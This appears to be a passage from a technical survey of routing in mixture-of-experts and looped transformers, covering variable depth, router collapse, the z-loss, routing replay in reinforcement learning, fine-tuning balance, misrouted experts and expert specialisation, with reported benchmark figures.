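A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, which gives it more depth without more parameters. Many looped models use the same number of passes for every token, including the mixture-of-experts model in *How to Loop MoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Mixture-of-Recursions (Bae and colleagues) added a router that sets the number of passes for each token.

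*Mixture-of-Recursions* (2025) tested both expert choice and token choice. With expert choice and up to three passes, all tokens go through the first pass, the highest-scoring two thirds continue to the second, and one third of all tokens reach the last. A token that drops out cannot return. With token choice, the router sets each token's number of passes once, at the start. *T-LoopFormer* (2026) also sets the number once, using a small network that takes the token's initial vector as input.

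The models in the table had the same training compute. Accuracy is the average over six benchmarks.

| Model | Parameters | Validation loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 315 million | 2.782 | 42.3% |
| Two passes for every token | 167 million | 2.808 | 42.6% |
| Up to two passes, expert choice | 167 million | 2.751 | 43.1% |
| Up to three passes, expert choice | 118 million | 2.793 | 42.6% |
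| Up to three passes, token choice | 118 million | 2.916 | 40.0% |

Part of the gain came from extra training text, since the model with up to two passes used less compute per token and could process 27 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. But when trained on 20 billion tokens, it still reached a loss of 2.775 with 25% fewer FLOPs than the ordinary transformer. Token choice, unlike expert choice, needs no correction for generation, but it did much worse. At the smallest scale, looping with a router did not match the ordinary transformer, which had 135 million parameters.

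A learned stopping rule should also beat stopping every token at the same depth. *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?* (2026) compares the two at about two passes. A rule trained one way was 0.051 bits per byte better than a model that stopped every token at the same depth, and a rule trained another way was 0.270 worse. Stopping at a fixed depth is hard to beat because the first few passes help most. In a model with 370 million parameters, the second pass lowered bits per byte from 1.221 to 1.137, while going from five passes to eight lowered it only from 1.091 to 1.088.

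### Serving tokens that need different depths

Variable depth saves arithmetic, but Bae (2025) warns in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms* that it can "paradoxically reduce throughput in batched inference", where a system handles many requests together. Suppose seven tokens in a batch of eight need two passes each and the other needs eight. If the finished tokens stay in the batch, the GPU does 64 token-passes instead of the necessary 22. Removing them saves the arithmetic, but the last six passes then process a single token, which uses the GPU poorly.

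A looped model uses the same weights on every pass, so when one token finishes early, a token at another depth can take its place in the batch. An ordinary transformer cannot do this because each layer has its own weights. With this method, Bae and colleagues' model with up to four passes generated text up to 2.06 times as fast as an ordinary transformer, but its predictions were slightly worse.

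The system in *Not All Loops Cost the Same* (Du, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses fewer passes for the prompt than for the answer, instead of routing each token separately. It gathers the tokens that need more passes into a smaller batch. Huginn, a looped model, handled 1.82 requests per second with 16 passes for most of the prompt and 32 for the answer. The fastest uniform setting with similar accuracy used 20 passes throughout and handled 1.54. With a split of 12 and 24 passes, however, Huginn was slightly slower and less accurate than with 12 throughout.

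### When every token skips, or none does

A skip router can collapse in two ways. If nearly all tokens enter a block, the router saves almost no computation. If nearly all tokens skip it, the block gets little gradient, as does a router that learns only through the block's output, so the collapse can sustain itself.

When Zhang and colleagues applied MoDification without the loss that encourages skipping, their three-billion-parameter model skipped very little, which came close to the first kind of collapse. It took 15.7 seconds, compared with 11.0 for the unmodified model. When they gave this loss ten times its usual weight, the model took 8.2 seconds, but its GSM8K score fell to 1.7, from 14.6 before conversion.

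*Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) reports the second kind of collapse in a small test on Shakespeare's text. With a strong penalty on depth, the active share fell to 3.6% and quality dropped by 5.9%. Weaker penalties did not cause it, and even without a penalty the router saved 20.4% of the computation. MoDification may have skipped less without its extra loss because it started from a trained model, whose blocks were already useful for most tokens.

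A fixed capacity rules out both kinds of collapse during training, but threshold methods need another safeguard. Router-Tuning's penalty disappears once the share of entering tokens reaches the target, so it doesn't push the share any lower. MoDification's loss is lowest when no token enters, so only the language-modelling loss keeps the model from skipping every token. Figliolia and Millidge use a controller that raises the threshold when too few tokens skip and lowers it when too many do. Each expert layer has its own threshold, but the attention layers share one, because requiring every attention layer to skip at the same rate raised the loss substantially.

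Fixing the number of tokens a router selects can still hide poor routing. In one version of Mixture-of-Recursions, two thirds of token positions were never selected for the last pass in any text in the test batch. That pass takes one third of the tokens, so we would expect this if the router picked the same positions in every text. Replacing the router's tanh function with a sigmoid removed the problem.

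With token choice, collapse would mean that every token takes the same number of passes. Bae and colleagues tried to prevent this by spreading tokens evenly over the possible depths. A strong balancing loss lowered imbalance (MaxVio) to 0.20 but gave a validation loss of 3.024, while expert biases left MaxVio at 0.85 and gave a validation loss of 2.908. An equal split may be the wrong aim here, since there is no reason to expect equal numbers of tokens to need one, two and three passes.

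## Unstable and drifting routes during training

Balancing methods control how many tokens each expert receives, but not whether a given token keeps going to the same experts. A token's route can change from one training step to the next, and in reinforcement learning it can even differ between two computations that use the same weights.

### Near-ties at the cutoff

With top-k selection, a tiny change in router scores can replace one expert with another. Suppose a token's two experts have gate weights of 0.62 and 0.38, and a third expert's logit is 0.01 below the second's. If the second expert's logit falls by 0.02, the third takes its place, and 38% of the mix comes from a different network. The next layer then receives a different vector, so its router may also select different experts.

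Near-ties between router scores should be more common in layers with hundreds of experts, because more scores lie close to the cutoff for selection. But the selected expert nearest the cutoff usually has the smallest gate weight, so swapping it for another changes less of the output when a token uses eight experts than when it uses one.

### How long routes keep changing

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *StableMoE*, measured changes in routing in a model with a BASE layer, which gives each token one expert. For each token in a validation set, they found the last point in training at which its expert differed from the final one. This point came after 20% of training for 40.9% of tokens, after 50% for 29.1%, and after 80% for 15.4%.

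Such changes waste some of the training, because a token updates experts that won't process it in the finished model. But the measure makes routing look less settled than it is, since a token that switches away for a single step late in training counts as much as one that moves permanently. The router also has to change some routes in order to improve.

StableMoE addresses drifting routes by learning them early and then freezing them. During the first tenth of training, a small second router learns to imitate the main one from the token's identity alone. It then chooses the experts for the rest of training and at inference. It works like a hash table with learned entries, although the gate weight still depends on context.

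| Routing | Test perplexity, 454 million expert parameters | Test perplexity, 3.2 billion expert parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 19.20 | 16.21 |
| BASE | 19.69 | 15.75 |
| Hash | 19.25 | 15.79 |
| StableMoE | 18.93 | 15.59 |

StableMoE had the lowest perplexity at both model sizes, but stability may not be the main reason. Hash routing never changes a route, yet it did no better than Switch in the smaller model and no better than BASE in the larger one. Both StableMoE and hash routing keep routes fixed for most or all of training, so StableMoE's advantage over hash routing must come from its learned routes and gate weights.

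*StableMoE* was one of several attempts to steady the routes. *Improving Routing in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Graph of Tokens* (2025) lists others, including a router whose random starting weights stay frozen, and proposes letting similar tokens influence one another's routes.

### The router z-loss

Selective precision reduces rounding errors in the router by using more digits. The router z-loss, which comes from the 2022 ST-MoE models, reduces them by keeping the logits small. For T tokens it is

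z-loss = (1/T) Σₜ (log Σⱼ exp zₜⱼ)²

where zₜⱼ is token t's logit for expert j. The logarithm is close to the largest logit when that logit is well above the others. For a token with logits of 20, 10 and 0, the squared term is about 400, and for logits of 2, 1 and 0 it is 5.8. The gradient on expert j's logit is

(2/T) pⱼ log Σᵢ exp zₜᵢ

where pⱼ is the softmax score. When the logarithm is positive, gradient descent lowers every logit, and the highest ones most.

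The z-loss doesn't balance load, because its formula contains no token counts. Suppose there are two experts and every token has logits of −0.105 and −2.303. Their exponentials are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1. The logarithm of their sum is zero, so the z-loss is also zero, even though top-1 routing sends every token to expert 1.

*OLMoE* (2024) compares training with and without the z-loss. Training with the z-loss, at a weight of 0.001, had fewer loss spikes, a lower loss and better benchmark results, but processed about 2% fewer tokens per second. The paper's comparison includes no other weight, so it doesn't show at what weight the benefit stops.

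The models in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* use a z-loss weight of 0.0001 and rely mainly on expert biases for balancing. According to the paper, the z-loss does not interfere with the biases because the router selects experts by sigmoid score plus bias, not by the logits themselves. This can only be approximately true, since lower logits also change the sigmoid scores and therefore the effect of a given bias. At such a small weight, though, the biases probably have time to adjust.

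In a 2026 blog post, Li, Jin and colleagues warn against using the z-loss for balancing. They trained models with about 50 billion parameters, of which about one billion were active per token, and 512 experts per layer. With a large z-loss weight, the experts in the last layer collapsed, but the same loss helped the first layers, where experts tended to remain too similar. The collapse is not obvious from the formula, since the gradient lowers the leading experts' logits most. The result supports keeping the weight small and checking each layer separately, rather than dropping the z-loss.

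They also propose a version of MaxVio that adds up each expert's gate weights instead of counting its tokens. If two experts each process 100 tokens, one with gate weights of 0.9 and the other with 0.1, the ordinary MaxVio is zero. The gate weights sum to 90 and 10, with a mean of 50, so the new version is (90 − 50)/50 = 0.8. Shazeer and colleagues called this sum an expert's importance and tried to even it out in 2017.

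### Anticipatory routing in DeepSeek-V4

Small logits did not prevent every failure at the largest scale. DeepSeek-AI had repeated spikes in the training loss while training DeepSeek-V4, and going back to an earlier saved state helped only temporarily. The spikes always came with extreme values in the expert layers, and routing seemed to make those values more extreme.

DeepSeek-AI's response, anticipatory routing, chooses experts with slightly older parameters. At step t, the model computes its outputs with the current parameters θₜ, but the routes come from θₜ₋Δₜ, the parameters from Δt steps earlier. To avoid keeping two copies of such a large model in memory, the training system fetches the batch for step t at step t − Δt, runs it through the model once to find the routes, and stores them for use at step t.

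Using the older routes adds about 20% to the training time while it is active, so an automatic detector switches it on only when the loss spikes. Training then goes back a short way, continues with the older routes for a while, and returns to normal. DeepSeek-AI reports negligible overall overhead and no loss of quality.

The delay may interrupt a feedback loop. Normally, an update that produces extreme values can immediately change the routes, which may send more tokens to the experts producing those values. With older routes, the latest update cannot affect which experts run. But DeepSeek-AI describes a full theoretical understanding as "an open question" and gives no figures for how many spikes the method prevented. It also limited the values inside the experts' feed-forward networks throughout training, so it is unclear how much anticipatory routing contributed on its own.

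### Two engines, two routes

Reinforcement learning often follows pretraining. The model generates several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the tokens of the better answers more probable. A fast inference engine generates the answers, and a separate training engine computes the gradients. The two engines use different routines and therefore round differently, so a routed model can send the same token to different experts in each engine.

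*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) measured how often a model routes the same tokens differently in the training and inference engines. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, sends each token to eight of 128 experts in each of 48 layers. It answered 2,048 mathematics problems in the inference engine, and the researchers then ran the same text through the training engine with the same weights. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. On average, a token's route differed in about six layers.

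Most of these differences did little harm. The average divergence between the two engines' token probabilities was only 0.0015, compared with 0.00064 for a model without experts. The bigger problem was a small number of tokens whose probabilities differed greatly. Differences of more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the routed model as in the one without experts.

Large differences matter because the training algorithm relies on a ratio of probabilities. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, multiplies each token's gradient by

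w = probability of the token now / its probability when the model wrote the answer

The ratio corrects for changes in the model since it generated the answer. Clipping then stops a token from contributing once its ratio has moved too far in the intended direction, above 1.27 or below 0.8 in these experiments. If a token switches experts, its ratio can change sharply even though the model has hardly changed.

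Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, split the full ratio into two factors:

(old model in the training engine / old model in the inference engine) × (new model in the training engine / old model in the training engine)

The first factor would be 1 if the engines agreed exactly. The second reflects real changes in the model, which build up when training makes several updates from one batch of answers. Routing can disturb both. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each update.

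### Routing replay

Routing replay removes the mismatch by recording which experts ran and using the same ones in training. The original version records the routes that the old model takes in the training engine, so it corrects only for route changes caused by updates to the model. Rollout routing replay, from Ma and colleagues, records the routes in the inference engine while the model generates text, so it also corrects for differences between the two engines.

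Let Iᵢ be 1 if expert i ran during writing and 0 if it did not. The gate weight in training is then

aᵢ = Iᵢ exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ Iⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the logits z come from the training engine. Only the selection is fixed, so the router still learns through the gate weights. In Ma and colleagues' test, this halved the divergence between the engines, to 0.00075, and made large differences about ten times rarer.

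DeepSeek has used the same method since its V3-0324 model, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes it as crucial for stable reinforcement learning.

The slowdown from replay depends on the software. Ma and colleagues measured 3.45%. *Relax* (2026) reports 32% for a training system called veRL and 1.9% for its own system, which moves the recorded routes in the background. Rewards rose equally fast with and without replay in that comparison, so a mismatch does not always cause visible harm.

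Replay also changes what training optimises, because training keeps improving the recorded experts even if the updated model would now prefer others. Zheng, Lin and colleagues point out that the original version of replay does not affect the first update from each batch, because the model has not changed yet, whereas rollout replay can alter every update.

*PR2* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tries to keep the recorded routes from going out of date. It adds a small matrix to each router that predicts how the router's logits will change over the next few updates. The model uses the predicted routes while generating text and replays them in training. On AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base reached 40.3% with this method, 12.3 points more than with ordinary replay. But Ma and colleagues had reached 60.9% on the same problems with the same starting model and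 rollout replay. Although their training set-up was different, the gap suggests that ordinary replay can do much better than it did in the *PR2* comparison.

### Weighting whole answers with GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), from Alibaba's Qwen team, leaves the routes alone and replaces the token ratios with one ratio for the whole answer:

s = (probability of the answer now / its probability when written)^(1/n)

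where n is the number of tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. GSPO clips whole answers instead of single tokens, and gives all the tokens in an answer the same weight.

*Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that the averaging makes GSPO robust, because the ratio s stays stable even if 10% of tokens switch experts. This is true only if the increases and decreases in probability roughly cancel. If 10% of tokens became half as probable and the rest did not change, s would be 0.5^0.1, or about 0.93, far outside GSPO's usual clipping limits of 0.9997 and 1.0004. In a 1,000-token answer, even a single token that became ten times less probable would lower s to 0.9977, which is also outside the limits.

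GSPO clips about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO, yet Zheng, Liu and colleagues found that it improved the model more with the same compute, even when GRPO used routing replay. Part of the benefit may therefore come from leaving out distorted answers and weighting the remaining tokens equally, not only from averaging.

The table shows Ma and colleagues' results with versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

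| Starting model | Updates per batch | Method | Best score | Step of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO | 48.8 | 120 |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO | 66.8 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GRPO with rollout replay | 68.1 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 8 | GSPO with rollout replay | 69.0 | none |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO | 62.2 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | GRPO with rollout replay | 71.8 | none |
| Base | 1 | GRPO | 61.7 | 105 |
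| Base | 1 | GRPO with rollout replay | 70.7 | none |

All three runs with plain GRPO collapsed within the 180 steps, and none of the runs with replay did. In the run that collapsed at step 60, the engines' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. With replay, the share stayed below 0.01%. Replay also raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real programming problems, from 31.8 to 38.6.

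The evidence that replay prevents collapse is stronger than the evidence on how much it improves the final model. The reported scores are the best of many evaluations during a single run, which favours longer runs. The differences between GSPO and replay are small. A simpler correction, which reweights tokens by the ratio between the engines and caps the weight at 2, came within 1.5 points of replay on the base model. On the fine-tuned model, it only delayed the collapse from step 60 to step 105.

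Routed models do not always fail under GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes one run that collapsed at step 10 and a later run of the same model that stayed healthy for all 50 steps. The paper recommends whole-answer ratios as the safer default.

In July 2025 the Qwen team presented GSPO as making replay unnecessary, but by December, after experiments that used hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, Zheng, Lin and colleagues on the team had returned to replay and again recommended token ratios. When each batch was used for only one update, a basic algorithm that corrected for the mismatch between engines was the most stable. With several updates per batch, training needed both clipping and replay.

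### Balancing after pretraining

Another question about stability is whether to keep pushing the router towards even load during fine-tuning on example answers. By then, the router has learned which experts to use for which text, and a balancing loss may undo some of that.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, instead pull the router gently towards its old choices. They first run every training example through the original model and record each expert's average softmax score, separately for the question and the answer. During fine-tuning, they add a bias to the logits:

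z′ᵢ = zᵢ + β (log πᵢ − mean of log π over all experts)

Here πᵢ is the recorded average, with extreme high and low values limited, and β sets the strength of the bias. An expert that the original model often used for this example gets a higher logit, but each token can still go to a different expert. The bias applies only during training.

After fine-tuning on 20,000 mathematics examples, Moonlight-16B-A3B had an average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks of 45.77% with the router prior bias, 31.91% with a balancing loss and 29.44% with neither. On six other benchmarks, the averages were 19.53%, 14.97% and 15.65%, respectively.

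The gap between 45.77% and 31.91% shows the benefit of staying near the old routes. It isn't evidence that the balancing loss does harm, because fine-tuning with that loss scored higher on mathematics than fine-tuning with neither method. Comparing the first two columns of this table, which give averages over all nine benchmarks, shows the effect of the loss itself.

| Model and training text | Neither | Balancing loss | Router prior bias |
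|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight, 20,000 mathematics examples | 20.3 | 20.6 | 28.3 |
| Moonlight, 20,000 programming examples | 33.3 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| Moonlight, about 94,000 mathematics examples | 40.4 | 31.2 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, 20,000 mathematics examples | 57.0 | 54.9 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-30B, 20,000 programming examples | 64.1 | 63.0 | 63.1 |

The balancing loss never helped much, and with the larger mathematics set it lowered the score by nine points, which is a good reason not to reapply it by default. The case for the router prior bias is weaker, because its large advantage over using neither method appeared only in the first two rows. Moonlight is also an imperfect test of "reapplying" a loss, since Lee and colleagues describe its router as balanced with expert biases.

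The form of the pull made little difference. Penalising changes to the router's weights gave 27.7 in the first row's test, and two penalties on its outputs gave 27.5 and 27.2. A much stricter version forced all tokens in a question or an answer to use the experts with the highest recorded averages. It scored only 24.1 on the same test, and its 31.5 on programming was slightly below fine-tuning with neither method. Because this version also stopped tokens within the same question or answer from using different experts, its poor results are not evidence against simply freezing the router.

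Lee and colleagues also tested the router z-loss alone. Fine-tuning Moonlight with it gave worse results than fine-tuning with neither method on both 20,000-example sets, though they ran it only once on each.

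## Poor routing under balanced load

A router that picked experts at random would spread the load almost evenly, regardless of what the tokens contain. Xu and colleagues therefore treat load balance, specialisation and the quality of each token's route as separate properties. A layer with an even load can still use experts that contribute almost nothing, or send tokens to poorly suited experts.

### Token vectors pulled towards the router

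Chi, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *On the Representation Collapse of Sparse Mixture of Experts*, argued that routing can damage the token vectors themselves. The gradient passes back through the router to the token's vector x, and from there to the earlier layers that produced it. With one expert k per token and softmax scores p, the layer returns x + pₖ Eₖ(x), and the gradient on x has two parts. One comes through the residual path and the expert. The other comes through the gate weight and equals

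Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) wⱼ

where wⱼ is expert j's row of the router matrix and ∂L/∂zⱼ is the gradient on its logit, as derived earlier for one expert per token. If expert k's output helps, gradient descent moves x towards wₖ and away from the other rows, so tokens that share an expert become more alike. All these changes also lie in a space with at most N dimensions, one per expert. In Chi and colleagues' models, that meant 32 dimensions out of 768.

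This result is called representation collapse. Unlike routing collapse, it can occur when every expert has the same load. But the argument shows only a tendency toward representation collapse, because the first part of the gradient can still move x in any of the 768 dimensions.

Their remedy keeps the router's comparison away from the full vector. A small matrix V first reduces x to 16 numbers, and the router then computes the cosine similarity with a short vector eᵢ for each expert:

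sᵢ = (V x · eᵢ) / (‖V x‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

Dividing by the lengths stops an expert from attracting tokens merely because its vector is long. The scores then lie between −1 and 1, which makes a softmax too flat. If one of 32 experts had a score of 1 and the rest had 0, the top expert's gate weight would be only 0.08. The router therefore divides the scores by a trained temperature. A temperature of 0.1 would raise that weight to 0.999.

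Chi and colleagues tested this on text in 94 languages, using a 12-layer model with a single expert layer. Both routers used a load-balancing loss.

| Model | Perplexity | Average on seven cross-lingual tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No experts | 23.51 | 61.4 |
| Ordinary router | 19.02 | 63.8 |
| Cosine router | 18.72 | 65.3 |

The gains are consistent, but the evidence that they come from preventing collapse is weaker. On one task, accuracy was 72.2% with both changes, 71.6% with neither, 71.5% with only the division by length, and 71.4% with only the reduction to 16 numbers, so neither change helped alone. Chi and colleagues also measured the ratio of variation in token vectors within groups to variation between groups, apparently grouping the tokens by expert. This ratio fell during training with the ordinary router and rose with theirs. Useful specialisation would also lower the ratio, since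 tokens with the same expert would become more alike and the groups would move apart.

Later results are mixed. *On the Role of Discrete Representation in Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2024) found that the experts' inputs in a language model grew more different throughout training, while the router's vectors settled after about 10,000 steps. This doesn't fit a simple account in which token vectors become more alike. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compared cosine and ordinary routers in models with 256 experts. Each expert's vocabulary was about 10% more concentrated with cosine routing, but specialisation by meaning was about the same. Ahrac and colleagues found that the router's vectors can also become too similar, in their model with a balancing loss.

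### Experts that receive tokens but contribute nothing

In an August blog post, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a failure that was not visible in load figures. They trained models with 60 and 180 billion parameters and 768 routed experts per layer, eight of them active per token. In the lowest expert layers, the routed experts' weights grew at first and then shrank, in some cases to less than a tenth of their starting size. Training and validation losses kept falling normally, and the load eventually looked well balanced. Yet switching off every routed expert in an affected layer barely changed the model's quality.

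The optimiser helps explain why the weights shrank. AdamW divides each weight's average gradient by a measure of the gradient's recent size plus a small constant ε, usually 10⁻⁸. This normally makes updates about equally large whatever the size of the gradient. But if a gradient stays near 10⁻¹⁰, the update is only 10⁻¹⁰ / (10⁻¹⁰ + 10⁻⁸), or about 1%, of its normal size. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, continues at full strength. With an ε of 10⁻¹², the same gradient would produce 99% of a normal update.

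Lowering ε or switching to Muon kept the weights from shrinking, but benchmark scores did not improve accordingly. Evidently, an expert can have normal-sized weights and still contribute little. Jin and colleagues trace the problem to the first few thousand training steps. If the later layers learn not to rely on the early experts then, those experts receive very little gradient afterwards and rarely recover.

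Jin and colleagues address the collapse by adding a temporary language-modelling loss to the first expert layer. The vectors leaving that layer go straight to the model's output layer, which uses them to predict the next token. Later layers cannot reduce this loss, so the first expert layer has to learn something useful itself. In the 180-billion-parameter model, they used the loss for only 4,000 of 135,000 training steps. It prevented the collapse, improved validation loss and load balance, and raised scores by 2.8 points on MMLU and 4.8 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the same test.

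This is good evidence that a brief early change can have lasting effects. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the routed experts, because the added loss also trains the attention and shared expert in the same layer.

Most of the experiments used a design sparser, narrower and deeper than usual to make the failure easier to see. But Jin and colleagues also found collapsed layers in three released models, MiMo-v2.5-pro, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8-Max. In some layers of Kimi K3, the expert biases overrode the router's first choice for more than 70% of tokens, occasionally promoting experts that the router had ranked below 400th. These overrides show that balancing can strongly affect selection, but finding out whether the promoted experts were worse would require running the alternatives.

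### Would another expert have done better?

Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested such alternatives in four open models. They had each model solve difficult problems and kept the solutions with correct answers. Then, for one token in one layer at a time, they replaced the experts the router had chosen with another set of the same size, recomputed the gate weights, and ran the rest of the model. They recorded the probability the model gave to the next token of the correct solution.

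For each token they tried 32 alternative sets of experts. They drew these from the router's 32 highest-scoring experts, adding random noise to the logits to vary the selection. The table gives results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B on hard mathematics problems, with tokens grouped by the average probability over the alternatives.

| Average probability over the alternatives | Share of tokens | Router's set was the best | Probability with router's set | Probability with best set |
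|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 78.7% | 51.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 50 to 90% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% or less | 6.9% | 0.8% | 40.2% | 60.6% |

The choice of experts hardly mattered for most tokens, but for the hardest ones, the best set raised the probability of the correct continuation by about 20 percentage points in the last layer of one model. The gain was smaller in that model's first and middle layers (11 and 13 points), perhaps because later layers can still correct a poor choice. In the last layers of the other three models, it ranged from 12 to 25 points.

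However, these figures make the router look worse than it is. Its set was the best only 0.8% of the time, compared with 3% if all 33 sets were equally likely to be best. But it ranked in the top ten for 36.7% of the hardest tokens, compared with 30.3% by chance. The router's set seems to be rarely the best but not especially bad, which makes sense because sets with more unusual experts can do much better or much worse.

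Picking the best of 32 sets also benefits from hindsight. If the probabilities varied at random from set to set with a standard deviation of ten points, the best of 32 would on average be about 20 points above the mean, as large as the gap in the table. The gap therefore shows that the choice of experts matters for hard tokens, but not that a router could have predicted the best set. Yoon and colleagues also warn that their measure may overstate the possible improvement where the token in the correct solution was a lucky choice.

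They therefore tested whether a router could learn from the comparisons. Using about 2,000 correct solutions, they trained only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001% of the model's parameters. When a sampled set of experts did better on a difficult token than the router's current set, training raised the scores of experts found only in the sampled set and lowered the scores of experts found only in the current set.

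This slightly raised the chance of solving a competition problem at least once in several attempts, in both Qwen3-30B-A3B and GPT-OSS-20B. Yoon and colleagues present the result as a sign that some errors come from routing, not as a finished method. The evidence is modest. When they applied the new router to the original solutions, it chose the best set of experts for 1.9% of the hardest tokens, up from 0.6%, but by the reported group averages, the probability over all tokens stayed just under 90%. Training the same router on the same solutions with the ordinary language-modelling loss would show how much the comparisons added.

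Load balancing cannot supply such comparisons, because it takes no account of how well an expert suits a token.

### What experts specialise in

Most studies of specialisation count which tokens go to which experts. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that, in a model with 32 experts, most experts received similar shares of code, books and web pages. Routing depended much more on the token itself. Tokens such as "ed" and "an" went to the same few experts whatever the surrounding text. One expert tended to receive "have", "has" and "had", and another "can", "will" and "would".

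These preferences formed early and then hardly changed, even when the share of code in the training data fell from 52% to 20% and the training objective changed. *OpenMoE* suggests that a token's usual expert becomes so much better at handling it that sending the token elsewhere raises the loss. Fixed routes can also make a balanced model unbalanced on new kinds of text. On conversations, some experts quickly reached their capacity limit, and the model then dropped many tokens late in the sequence. Fine-tuning on conversations did not noticeably help.

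*OLMoE* also found that much of the routing is set early in training, but it found more specialisation by subject. After 1% of training, up to 60% of the eight experts chosen for each token matched the finished model's, compared with 12.5% by chance. The paper measures specialisation as the share of a domain's tokens that use a given expert, which would be 12.5% with even routing. One expert in the first layer processed nearly all tokens from scientific papers. General web text was spread much more evenly across experts.

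The two findings can both be true, because each domain has its own vocabulary. Suppose an expert processes every equals sign and nothing else, and equals signs make up 5% of the tokens in code but 0.1% in novels. By the domain measure, the expert is 50 times as active on code, although context never affects its selection. A likely example is an OLMoE expert that is active on both code and scientific papers and favours measurement terms such as "GHz" and "sq". But vocabulary doesn't fully explain the routing, because in OLMoE's later layers it was more closely related to the token the model was about to predict than to the current one, and that prediction depends on context.

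Experts also specialise more in some models than in others. Mixtral's experts specialise little by domain, possibly because its developers started from copies of one trained feed-forward network. Wang, Zhu and Chen found that ordinary top-k routing in small models with eight experts used most experts about equally across domains. With their ReLU router, one expert in a middle layer received more than half of the tokens from code, scientific papers and a technical question site.

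Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick argue that both vocabulary and subject affect routing only through the token's vector. In early layers, the vector mostly reflects the token's identity, while in later layers it contains more context. In GPT-OSS-20B, they found that the first layer sent the word "apple" to much the same experts in everyday text and in code, but the experts differed more in later layers. They attribute *OpenMoE*'s contrary result to insufficient training. That is possible, but they compared only one word and one short sentence, in a model that differs from OpenMoE in other ways too.

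Their account explains why similar tokens share experts, but the groups are still hard to interpret. They ran solutions to 30 competition problems through three models and compared which experts processed most of the tokens. Solutions to the same problem written by two different language models shared only about 60% of these experts, about the same as solutions to two different problems written by one language model. The writer's way of writing therefore seems to affect routing as much as the problem does.

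In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a small group of experts received most of the gate weight in every subject of MMLU, in all three models they examined. These experts mainly handled syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less-used ones handled subject knowledge. But MMLU questions all have the same format, which may explain part of the overlap between subjects.

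Some evidence from individual neurons inside experts suggests that experts specialise by subject. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified neurons that responded to only one domain. On text not used to identify these neurons, experts with an unusually large share of one domain's neurons received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the routing from that domain than from others.

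The tokens an expert receives can follow a clear pattern without showing what the expert does with them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore also measures which words an expert's output makes more likely. This method works best in the middle and later layers, where the vectors are easier to translate into words.

Removing experts is a more direct test, but the result depends on the text used. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick kept only the 12 most-used of 32 experts in the last two layers of GPT-OSS-20B. The loss rose by less than 10% on prompts but much more on answers the model had to generate. With a test on prompts alone, the other 20 experts would have seemed nearly useless.

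### Tests with a known division of labour

In ordinary text, nobody knows which expert each token should use. *MoE Routing Testbed* (Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a dataset whose tokens could plausibly be routed by language. It contains equal amounts of Wikipedia text in eight languages, including Thai, Hindi and Arabic. The model has one layer of 32 experts and uses four per token, so each language can have its own group of four.

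When a separate classifier can confidently identify a token's language, a reference router sends the token only to that language's experts. Digits, punctuation and other ambiguous tokens, about half of the total, can go to any expert. This router achieved a lower loss than every learned router tested, while sending every token to its language's experts gave the worst result. The reference router is therefore a useful target, though its assignment is not necessarily the best possible.

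Falke and colleagues measure purity and utilisation. Purity is the share of an expert's tokens that come from its most common language, averaged over experts and ignoring ambiguous tokens. An expert with 80 Thai and 20 Hindi tokens has a purity of 80%. Utilisation is the sum of the experts' shares of the load, with each capped at an equal share. If four experts have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the load, the cap is 25% and utilisation is 25 + 25 + 20 + 10 = 80%.

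Across Falke and colleagues' 98 configurations, the number of sequences balanced together mattered most, as in Qiu and colleagues' experiments. Stronger balancing within single sequences raised utilisation but lowered purity, and balancing over up to 64 sequences largely removed this trade-off. The choice between a balancing loss, expert biases, Sinkhorn routing and BASE-style assignment made little difference at that scale. But when Falke and colleagues added a tight capacity limit, the harm from dropped tokens outweighed the benefit of specialisation, and strong balancing within short stretches of text worked best.

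They then trained models with 9.6 billion parameters on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, balancing the load over 4, 16 or 64 sequences. Utilisation was about 96% in all three cases, yet the loss was clearly lower when the load was balanced over more sequences, especially on mathematics and scientific papers.

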